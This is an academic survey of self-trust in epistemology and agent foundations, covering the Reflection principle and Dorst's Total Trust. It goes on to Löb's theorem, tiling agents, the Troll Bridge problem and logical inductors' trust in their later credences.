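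*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects other counterexamples. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent confident now that you can fly. In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti but know you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires you to be 10 percent confident that you are eating it now.

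Van Fraassen (1995) offered a new defence of Reflection that doesn't rely on Dutch books. He also replied that most of his critics' examples resemble the case of Ulysses, who foresees a period when his mind will not work properly. But a person who fears reasoning badly about a hypothesis is in much the same position, so she needs a principle that covers these cases.

Briggs argues that you should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that the evidence you come to accept will be true. Given some idealizing assumptions, Reflection then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The drug and the forgotten dinner are no longer counterexamples, because in both cases you expect to end up with a credence that your evidence doesn't support.

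One of Briggs's examples meets both conditions. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs thinks that if she expects true evidence to change her mind in the same way, she should be less confident now. This seems right, because otherwise she would be ignoring what she knows about how such discoveries turn out.

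### Allowing for expected mistakes

Few people can be certain that they will conditionalize, so Briggs adds a correction for expected mistakes:

Pr(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence that true evidence would support. In Patrick Maher's example, your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If he says "heads", there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly, and a 5 percent chance that he guessed wrongly. His report therefore supports a credence of 0.95 in heads, but yours will be 1. So D is 0.05, and if you suppose that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95 percent confident of it.

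The correction is the same if your mistakes are rarer but larger. Suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will be certain of what he reports either way. Your certainty is justified after a slow report, but after a fast one, which you expect a tenth of the time, the evidence supports a probability of only 0.5. On average, your confidence will again be too high by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

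With LSQ, the correction cancels all of the drug's effect. If your credence that you can fly is now 0.001, D is 0.989, and learning that you will become 99 percent confident leaves your credence at 0.001. For Ann, who might become 95 percent confident of heads when the evidence supports only two-thirds, D is about 0.28.

Like Bayes's theorem, this rule is useful because it breaks a hard question into easier parts. But it follows from the definition of D, so anyone with coherent credences already satisfies it, whatever she thinks of her later self. She still has to decide what counts as a mistake, because the rule doesn't specify that. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a university where every professor thinks it acceptable to choose to believe in God. She expects that if she enrolled, she would become 90 percent confident that God exists. She might see this change as damage to her judgment,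 as learning to notice evidence she had missed, or as some of each. Depending on her answer, the correction ranges from very large to nothing.

D can also be zero for someone who reasons badly. Suppose that whenever a person ends up with a credence of 0.6, her evidence is equally likely to have supported 0.4 or 0.8. Her errors cancel out, so she satisfies Reflection at that credence, but Briggs would call this a lucky coincidence.

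Briggs argues that this Dutch book shows self-doubt, which can be reasonable, while the Dutch book against people who fail to conditionalize shows incoherent credences. Briggs tests for the difference by asking what the same bets would pay if the person's credences had been different. At the party, your loss is guaranteed only because you would become overconfident if you got drunk, and would then buy back the ticket for too much. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that this test wrongly classes some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Even if that is right, the bookmaker's profit is no reason to adopt a drunk person's opinion of how well she throws darts.

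### Why Reflection fails for a modest reasoner

Briggs's conditions concern your present doubts about your later self. A separate problem arises if your later self will have doubts about itself.

Dorst argues in *Evidence* that people often should have such doubts. Suppose you and a colleague look at two spoons, and you are fairly confident that the top one is longer. You know your colleague has the same evidence and judges it as well as you do, but she is less confident. Most philosophers think you should then become less confident too. If you were certain that you had judged the evidence correctly, you could conclude that she had misjudged it and ignore her. So you have to be a modest reasoner to take her disagreement seriously.

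Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, use a small model to show why Reflection can't hold towards a modest reasoner. There are two possibilities, a and b, and the evidence is ambiguous, supporting a credence in a of 0.7 if a is true but only 0.4 if b is true. An expert, who could be your later self, always has the credence that the evidence supports.

If a is true, the expert is 70 percent confident of a and 30 percent confident of b. She is therefore 30 percent confident that the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 instead of her own 0.7. She may know what her credence is without knowing that it is right.

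Suppose you learn that the expert's credence in a is 0.7. Reflection tells you to adopt the same credence. But she has that credence only if a is true, so you should be certain of a. You can draw this conclusion because you know that the expert's credence is 0.7, while she herself is unsure of that. The same problem arises with any modest expert, so you can satisfy Reflection only if you are certain that the expert doesn't doubt what her own opinion is.

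### Why New Reflection is too weak

One repair, called New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned that hers was the expert opinion. In the model, an expert with a credence of 0.7 would become certain of *a* if she learned this. You also become certain of *a*, so you satisfy the principle.

But New Reflection also lets you defer to someone you know to be wrong. Dorst and colleagues change the numbers so that the supposed expert is only 20 percent confident of a if a is true, and 80 percent confident of a if b is true. Suppose you give a and b a credence of 0.5 each. If you learned that her credence in a was 0.2, you would be certain of a. She would be too, if she learned that hers was the expert opinion. You therefore satisfy New Reflection, although she is always more confident of whichever is false.

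You would be foolish to let this expert bet for you. If she can bet $1 at even odds on either a or b, she will always choose the losing side, whereas you could expect to break even by choosing a side yourself. New Reflection doesn't account for this because it covers only what she would think if she had no doubts about herself, and she bets on what she actually thinks.

### Trust and Total Trust

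Dorst's solution is to replace "exactly" with "at least". In its simplest form, his principle is that, given that the expert's credence in a claim is at least t, yours should be at least t:

Pr(A | the expert's credence in A is at least t) ≥ t

If an expert's credences tend to be higher when a claim is true, learning her exact credence can count against the claim, because it may be the lowest credence she could have had. Learning that her credence is at least a given level doesn't have this problem. In the first model, if you learn that the expert is at least 70 percent confident of a, you become certain of a, which satisfies the principle. In the second, if you learn that she is at least 80 percent confident of a, you become certain that a is false, which violates the principle.

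The principle also rules out some ways of ignoring higher-order evidence. For example, you couldn't be 70 percent confident both that the top spoon is longer and that your evidence supports less confidence than that.

Dorst calls his full principle Trust. It extends the same rule to credences that are conditional on something else, such as your credence that it will rain if the wind changes. He showed that anyone who always prefers to use free evidence must satisfy Trust, and he expected the reverse to hold too. Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample, a bet whose result depends on which of three possibilities is true:

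| | First | Second | Third | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences if the first is true | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's credences if the second is true | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's credences if the third is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

You satisfy Trust with these credences. But the expert will accept the bet whichever possibility is true, and you think it is a losing bet, so you would rather decide for yourself. So trusting someone about each claim separately is not enough when a decision depends on several claims at once.

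Total Trust closes this gap by applying the rule to estimates of any quantity. An estimate is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The quantity X could be tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

In the counterexample, the expert's estimate of the payoff is always at least 0.30. Total Trust would require yours to be at least 0.30 too, but it is −0.26.

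### Handing over every decision

Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting her opinions determine your choice as by using your present ones. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. She would use her opinions to pursue your goals, so total trust concerns only what she believes.

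If Total Trust fails, you have a reason to keep some decision for yourself. Suppose the expert will value a gamble at either $10 or $5, and given that she values it at $10, you value it at only $8. If she has to choose between the gamble and $9 in cash, she will take the gamble when she values it at $10 and the cash when she values it at $5. You would rather take the cash every time. The harder half of the proof shows that if Total Trust holds for every quantity, there is no decision you would rather keep.

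#### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if people who use it always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number, so they have no reason to misreport what they think. One such measure is squared error, the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth.

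A single measure of accuracy isn't enough, as an example adapted from *Deference Done Better* shows. Suppose you are 20 percent confident that you are ill. If you are ill, thinking about your symptoms will make you certain of it. If you are healthy, thinking about them will worry you and raise your confidence to 40 percent. Your average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 now and will be 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 after you have thought, so thinking makes you more accurate by this measure.

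But suppose that a treatment is worth 70 to you if you are ill and −30 if healthy. After thinking, you will always choose it, because it will seem worth at least 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 10. By your present credence of 20 percent, it is worth 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 30 = −10, so you would rather decide now. Your present opinion would score better on a measure that gave more weight to errors between 20 and 40 percent.

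Some philosophers argue that squared error is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, you can expect your later self to be more accurate and still have good reason not to let it make a decision. Dorst and colleagues treat the connection between accuracy and good decisions as a reason to accept many measures. The example shows that thinking about a hypothesis could bring you closer to the truth on average without leading to better choices.

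#### How much an expert can doubt herself

An expert can also lose your trust by doubting herself too much. Dorst and colleagues prove that, for you to trust her, her opinion must be a mixture of what she would think without self-doubt and the other opinions she thinks might be the expert one. In both models, if a is true, she would be certain of a without self-doubt. In the first model, the other opinion is a credence of 0.4, and her 0.7 is halfway between 0.4 and 1. In the second, the other opinion is a credence of 0.8, and her 0.2 is not between 0.8 and 1, so she doubts herself far too much.

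Your own opinion must also be a mixture of the expert's possible opinions. In the first model, you can totally trust the expert only if your credence in a is between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose your credence is 0.8, and you can take a bet that wins $25 if a is true and loses $75 if b is true. You value the bet at $5 and would take it, but the expert will decline it even if her credence is 0.7, since she will then value it at −$5.

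This may be the believer's position. If he is sure of his faith and sure that inquiry would weaken it whether or not it is true, he doesn't trust the inquiry. He could try to make his opinions consistent with trust by becoming less confident now, or conclude that the inquiry would mislead him. Total Trust doesn't determine which he should do.

### Trusting your later self

The theorem gives self-trust an exact meaning when applied to your later self. You totally trust your later self when you would let it make every decision rather than decide now. A theorem about logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that learn about mathematics, has a similar form.

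If you are certain to conditionalize on true evidence, this trust follows automatically. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proves that your present credences then satisfy Reflection towards your updated ones, which implies Total Trust. Good's theorem is the corresponding result for decisions.

Ann might overreact instead of conditionalizing, so she doesn't totally trust her later self. However small the chance of overreacting, there is some bet she would rather settle before looking. But if that chance is 5 percent, she should still look at the first flip in her second coin problem. Total trust would require her to leave every decision to her later self, and here she faces only one. So a person can have good reason to think about a hypothesis even if she doesn't totally trust herself to do it.

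A reasoner can be modest and still totally trust her later self. Neth proves that every modest reasoner faces some decision in which she should refuse free information, but Neth assumes that her mistakes have nothing to do with which act is best. That assumption fails in the first model, where the expert's credence in a is higher when a is true, so her departures from your starting credence help her choose well. At even odds, she would always bet on the right side, although she is never sure that her opinion is the right one. A later self that has doubts can therefore deserve more trust than one that has none, if its opinions follow the truth closely enough.

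Handing over decisions means letting your later opinions settle them, and you can trust those opinions without trusting your later desires. Salamon's former smoker could be sure he would form accurate beliefs about nicotine and still be right not to read about it, because he expects to use those beliefs as an excuse to smoke.

The link between opinions and decisions is also weaker for people who have a range of credences instead of a single one, because they can defer to a later opinion without wanting to have it before they choose. In a puzzle that Molinari discusses, Jack knows whether a claim is true, and you have no idea. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He writes the claim on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, and writes its negation on the other side. Before he tosses the coin, your credence in heads is 1/2, and a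 bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails is worth $5. If the coin lands with the claim face up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads becomes as indefinite as your credence in the claim. The same happens if the negation lands face up. You might then decline the bet, and some theories allow you to pay not to see the coin. Molinari shows that, on suitable versions of Total Trust, you still count as deferring to your better-informed self.

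### Trust limited to one subject

Most people trust others only about certain subjects, and they can trust themselves the same way. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to your future self about how busy you will be next month, but not about how much you should work today. They define trust on a subject by applying the rule only to quantities that depend on that subject.

*Local Trust*, a forum post based on their work, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster. You think there is a 40 percent chance of rain tomorrow. She will make one of four forecasts:

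| Alice's forecast | Chance that she makes it | Your credence in rain if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Reflection fails because when Alice forecasts a 75 percent chance of rain, your credence in rain is 70 percent. But you still trust her about rain. Given that her forecast is *at least* 75 percent, your credence is exactly 75 percent, because she sometimes says 100 percent and is then always right.

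Suppose that you can take a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. It breaks even at 72 percent. If you decide now, you decline and get nothing. If Alice decides, she accepts at both of her higher forecasts. The bet is worth −$2 to you when she says 75 percent and $28 when she says 100 percent, so letting her decide is worth

1/3 × (−2) + 1/15 × 28 = $1.20.

You can do better still if you hear Alice's forecast and then decide for yourself. Accepting only when she says 100 percent is worth about $1.87. Your opinion of *her* can still be useful even if you trust her more than your present opinion.

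A reader of the post asked what this example has to do with limited trust, since it is only about rain and Alice's forecasts. You trust Alice about rain but not about how good her forecasts are. Suppose the same bet is cancelled unless she says 75 percent. She would accept it, and you would lose $2 on average whenever it went ahead. You wouldn't let her decide whether to accept it, because the outcome depends on her forecast as well as the weather.

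On some subjects, your later self may be like Alice, slightly overconfident but still a better guide than your present opinion. But you can't hear its opinion and then correct it with your present judgment, as you could with Alice's, because by then its opinion will be yours. You would need to make a rule in advance, such as accepting the bet only if you end up certain of rain, and then keep to it.

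The credence of 0.95 that Ann might reach is overconfident, like Alice's 75 percent, but Ann has no better-founded high credences to offset it. So she doesn't trust her later self about the coin, even if she does about mortgages. Someone who reasons well about medicine and badly about religion can likewise let her later self make her medical decisions but not her religious ones.

Many decisions depend on more than one question. Whether to leave a religious community may depend both on whether its teachings are true and on how your family would react. If you trust your later self only about your family, you can't leave the whole decision to it. Even trusting it about each question separately might not be enough, as the bet on three possibilities shows. Dorst and colleagues proved that trusting someone's estimate of a quantity is equivalent to expecting it to be more accurate than yours, but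 they only conjectured that if you totally trust someone on a subject, you would let them make every decision that depends on it.

### Trust that nobody has earned

All of these principles compare your present opinions with your opinion of your later ones, without testing either against the world. In a comment on *Local Trust*, its author explains that whether you trust Alice depends on your own reaction to her forecasts, so it isn't settled by whether she is actually well calibrated.

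You can therefore totally trust a later self that will reason terribly. Suppose someone believes LSQ opens the mind to truths that sober people miss. She thinks that if she becomes 99 percent confident that she can fly, there will be a 99 percent chance that she can. She satisfies Reflection about flying and would gladly let her drugged self decide whether to jump off a roof. A person joining a cult may likewise think that reading more of its teachings will bring her closer to the truth. She can then completely trust her later self on that subject, which makes her less likely to take precautions.

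The believer could also make the opposite mistake. He might be an excellent judge of religious arguments without knowing it, and so refuse to leave the decision to his later self, who would have made it well.

This doesn't make the account wrong. It describes what a person is committed to when she trusts her later conclusions, and it can expose a conflict in her views. Someone who says she trusts her own reasoning but wouldn't let it settle a bet has to give up either the claim or the refusal. But removing the conflict won't show her how well she reasons. You think letting Alice decide about the $28 bet is worth $1.20. If it rains on only half the days when she says 75 percent, letting her decide will lose you about $5.47 on average, and you won't find that out until you look at her record.

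## What a reasoner can prove about its own reliability

To get better grounds for trusting its later conclusions, a reasoner could try to prove they will be correct. This is hard even for a reasoner that never makes a mistake. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, and people trying to design agents that trust themselves have had to find ways around it.

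### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms about the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for "the system can prove φ".

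You might expect a good system to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ. In words, this is "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". According to Löb's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do so:

If the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The system can therefore prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ" only when it can prove φ. It can prove "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable in this system, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. If it could prove the corresponding statement for 0 = 1, it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

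The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If the system can prove L, then φ", and suppose that the system proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Then the system can prove "if there is a proof of L, then φ", since this is what L means.
2. The system can also check the proof of L, so it can prove that there is one.
3. Putting these together, it can prove φ.
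4. By the endorsement □φ → φ, it follows that φ is true.
5. So if there is a proof of L, then φ. But this is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
6. Since there is a proof of L, φ is true.

Without the endorsement, the argument would stop at step 3.

Löb's theorem doesn't show that Peano arithmetic is unreliable. Most mathematicians think everything it proves is true, and a stronger system can prove that it is consistent. But then we need a reason to trust the stronger system. A reasoner that relies on formal proof has this difficulty even if every step it takes is correct, unlike Neth's modest reasoner, who doubts herself because she might make a mistake.

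### Approving a successor that reasons as you do

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action meets some standard, and asked whether it would build another agent like itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that does so as tiling itself, because the design repeats from one agent to the next like tiles on a floor. The question also matters for an agent that never builds another agent but can rewrite its own program, because leaving the program alone amounts to choosing its later self as its successor.

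*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a simple example that cousin_it devised. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. You want the program to accept the chocolate, and to accept a wide range of successors as long as they, their successors and so on will all accept the chocolate too. A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

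An obvious design is a program, Bot, that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y only if it can prove that Y is good. If Bot's formal system proves only truths, Bot is good. But Bot can't accept an exact copy of itself, for the following reason:

1. To accept the copy, Bot has to prove that the copy is good.
2. The copy accepts any Y that it can prove is good. So Bot has to prove, for every Y, that if there is a proof that Y is good, then Y is good.
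3. One possible Y is a program that refuses chocolate, and Bot can easily prove that this program is not good.
4. For this Y, step 2 therefore requires Bot to prove that its system will never prove a particular falsehood, which amounts to proving that the system is consistent.
5. By Löb's theorem, Bot can prove this only if its system is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle. Bot could accept a successor that used a weaker formal system. For example, if Bot's system had an extra axiom stating that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, Bot could accept a successor that used Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor could accept only programs that used a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

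#### Asking only for a proof

Payor gets around the obstacle by redefining "good". A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The new Bot accepts Y only if it can prove that Y is good. To accept its copy, it has to prove that whenever there is a proof that Y is good, there is a proof that Y is good. This is trivially true, so the Bot accepts the copy.

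The new Bot also accepts every successor that the old one would have accepted. One reader worried that the self-referential definition might have many solutions, so that Bot would trust only programs that used the same one. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are equivalent.

Payor says the idea is at least 13 years old and calls the solution brittle. For instance, the new Bot rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness exists, without finding that proof. To accept the program, Bot would have to show that proving a proof exists guarantees that it does, and it can't show this in general.

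The solution lowers the standard. The new Bot knows that each successor will come with a proof, but it still can't show that the proofs' conclusions are true. Someone outside who trusts the formal system can conclude that every successor will accept the chocolate, so the new Bot is useful to her, although her confidence has to come from somewhere other than Bot.

Another commenter suggested settling for a high probability that successors will accept the chocolate. The probability of failure would have to shrink with each generation. If it stayed at 1 percent, the chance that 100 generations in a row would accept the chocolate would be 37 percent. If it started at 1 percent and halved each time, the chance that every generation would accept it would stay above 98 percent, however many there were. Payor agreed that realistic cases may need probabilities, but asked what reason there would be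 to trust them.

### Refusing to cross a safe bridge

Bot's trouble with proofs leads it to reject a successor that would have served it well. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), an agent that reasons about its own reliability gives up a gain that was there for the taking. The underlying result is due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the first version means that the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

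| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has an earlier version without the troll, where the payoffs are 10, 0 and 5 instead.

The agent uses Peano arithmetic to look for proofs of what each act would pay, and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds no proofs, it doesn't cross. It can reason as follows:

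1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I would do that only if I had found a proof that crossing pays more, such as +10.
3. Crossing can't pay both −10 and +10, so the two proofs together show that I don't cross. But it is also provable that I cross, because anyone can check that I found the second proof and that my program then makes me cross. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.
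4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing pays −10.

The agent can also prove that not crossing yields 0, so it doesn't cross. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would have let the agent cross, and the agent would have received 10.

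One commenter pointed out that Demski's first presentation applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses, and applying the theorem under an assumption isn't valid in general. The order of steps above, which Demski uses in a later variant, avoids this problem.

#### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that needs proof would understandably stay off the bridge, because it can't prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. An agent that weighs probabilities can make the same mistake, with less excuse. If it thought there was a 1 percent chance that the troll would blow up the bridge, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

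Demski gives this second agent credences that respect every proof, and adds a rule that the agent crosses if it ever becomes certain that it won't. In logic, "if I cross, then X" is true for any X if the agent doesn't cross, so without this rule the agent could prove that it won't cross, infer that crossing would be a disaster, and stay put for that reason. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the rule.

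Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent will then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent is then certain that crossing would end badly, however small the risk seemed before. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit.

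#### What would happen if it crossed

The argument assumes that what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed must match whatever it can prove follows from its crossing. Critics think this assumption is the mistake. One commenter said that the agent's conclusion would suit only an observer. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge can infer that its reasoning has gone wrong and expect an explosion. The commenter argued that an agent deciding what to do should consider only what crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't make arithmetic inconsistent.

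In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski blocks the argument at the step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". On this view, the agent's expectations about crossing should be accurate in the cases where it does cross, but they don't have to follow from proofs. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can therefore expect to cross this one safely. A commenter worried that such an agent would ignore a conclusive proof that its expectations were wrong. Demski replied that an agent has to accept this to cross the bridge, and that an agent with such expectations would never find the proof, because the argument for it would no longer work.

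Others defended the agent. One summarised its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe, so I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She thinks only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves. So she concludes that she would bungle the checkmate if she made this move, and she doesn't make it.

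Demski later conceded that a bad-looking move can be a sign that you are playing badly today and should be careful. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because you expect to play badly after making it. The same distinction applies to the people Salamon describes. Someone who has watched friends become disoriented by the simulation argument has a reason to be wary of it. But if she refuses to consider it only because considering it would show that she had become disoriented, her reasoning is circular, like that of the agent at the bridge.

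#### Not thinking about the proof

One commenter proposed that the agent could avoid finding the proof by reminding itself that it is generally reasonable, concluding that crossing will probably be fine, and then not thinking any further. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its thinking is least reliable. If it then wrongly decided that some other line of thought was harmful, it would have no way to correct the mistake.

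Erasing a harmful thought and returning to an earlier state, which the commenter also suggested, would not always protect the agent. Suppose a predictor rewards one act and punishes all others, but only for agents that have discovered this scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then erases the discovery can still be punished, and no longer knows which act would avoid it.

These objections are strong when the agent makes up the rule as it goes along. Someone who knew about the troll beforehand could still give the agent a rule against this one kind of argument, much as Ann can rule out the very risky bets. But that person would need to know which arguments to exclude.

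### Credences in mathematical claims

Bot and the first agent at the bridge depend on proof. Most reasoners also have opinions about mathematical questions they haven't settled, but standard probability theory doesn't allow such opinions. Someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 would have to be certain either that it is or that it isn't.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a reasoner whose credences are market prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a statement is 0.5 today, anyone can buy the share from it or sell the share to it for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs that reveal which shares will pay out.

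The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at the current prices. It is efficient if the computation it needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

Suppose a program always outputs an even number, but nobody has proved this. A trader could buy a share in "the next output is even" whenever it cost less than 99 cents, and make at least a cent each time. Over infinitely many outputs, its profits would be unlimited. A logical inductor must therefore eventually price these shares close to $1, often long before anyone can run the program far enough to check. If the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the inductor's credence that a distant digit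 is a 7 will settle at about 10 percent.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can do this. The program combines all the efficient traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

A logical inductor can also have credences about its own credences without running into paradox. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying it if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since it would then be true, and by selling it if the price were clearly above, since it would then be false. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents in such a way that no trader can tell whether it is above or below.

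### How a logical inductor trusts its later credences

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems relating an inductor's current credences to its future ones. Here, n is today and m is a later day. Pₙ and Pₘ are the inductor's credences on those days, and Eₙ and Eₘ are its estimates.

#### Present estimates match expected later ones

The theorem on expected future expectations concerns any quantity Xₙ between 0 and 1 that the inductor could estimate today or on day m:

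Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

The inductor's estimate today is close to the estimate it expects to have later, and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Reflection places a similar requirement on credences.

Suppose a share in φ costs 60 cents today, but the inductor expects it to cost 70 cents next year. The inductor will pay 70 cents today for a contract that pays the holder whatever a share in φ costs next year. A trader can sell it this contract for 70 cents and buy a share for 60. Next year she sells the share for what she owes on the contract, so she keeps 10 cents whatever the price is. If gaps like this kept appearing, she could repeat the trade forever, so an inductor has to close them.

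#### Learning that you will be confident

The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor thinks on the supposition that its later credence in φₙ will be above some level p. Roughly,

Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If an inductor learned that it would later be more than 80 percent confident of a claim, and learned nothing else, it would be at least about 80 percent confident now. Dorst's Trust principle has almost the same form.

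The exact statement avoids dividing by the probability that the later credence will be above p:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × I(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[I(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)]

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. I is 0 if the later credence is p or less, and rises smoothly to 1 as that credence increases through a narrow band above p. A sharp cut-off would bring back the problem with statements about their own price, because the inductor can't determine exactly whether such a price is above or below the cut-off.

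This theorem also follows from a trade. Suppose the inductor thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its later credence in φ will be above 0.8, but that even then φ would be only 60 percent likely. Ignoring the narrow band, it will make two deals:

- It will sell for 15 cents a ticket that pays $1 if its later credence is above 0.8 and φ is true.
- It will pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays 80 cents if its later credence is above 0.8.

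A trader who takes both deals is 5 cents ahead. If the later credence is 0.8 or less, neither ticket pays anything. If it is higher, her ticket is worth the same as a share in φ, which she can sell for more than the 80 cents she owes.

Ann could lose money in a similar way, because she doubts a later self that might overreact. Her doubt is reasonable, but an inductor can't have the same doubt indefinitely. If its later credences were too high and an efficient trader could recognise this, the trader would profit by selling to it until it corrected them. Its trust is therefore better supported than the trust of the person who believes LSQ reveals the truth, because incoming proofs test its credences.

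### What the theorems leave out

These results hold in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm approaches it very slowly. On any particular day, an inductor may distrust its later credences completely, or trust them when it shouldn't. Its credences could be absurd for the first million days, because changing its prices on finitely many days doesn't stop it from being a logical inductor. The results therefore give little assurance to someone who wants to think about infinite ethics this year, since she will reach only a few conclusions about it in her life, and perhaps no proof will ever show whether they were right.

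The theorems also assume that the same algorithm, running correctly, will produce the later credences. A person deciding whether to trust her later self has to allow for the possibility that drink, a stroke or someone tampering with her mind will impair her reasoning.

The theorems are also limited to beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues state that a logical inductor doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about. Demski describes what can happen when an agent uses one to choose its actions and meets the troll repeatedly. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 on each crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the proof that crossing pays −10, and it stops crossing. Demski doesn't give the full derivation, but if it is correct, an agent can trust its later credences in the way the theorems describe and still abandon a good habit because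 of a valid argument.

### Recent work on trusting later decisions

Since 2024, Demski and collaborators have been trying to prove that an agent will trust its own later decisions. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski explains that he has lost interest in getting around the Löbian obstacle because probabilistic results look strong enough and have fewer suspicious features. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

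*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self in any of a given set of ways. This differs from Total Trust, which concerns only whether you would let someone's opinions settle your decisions, because an agent can reason perfectly and still want to change what it will do.

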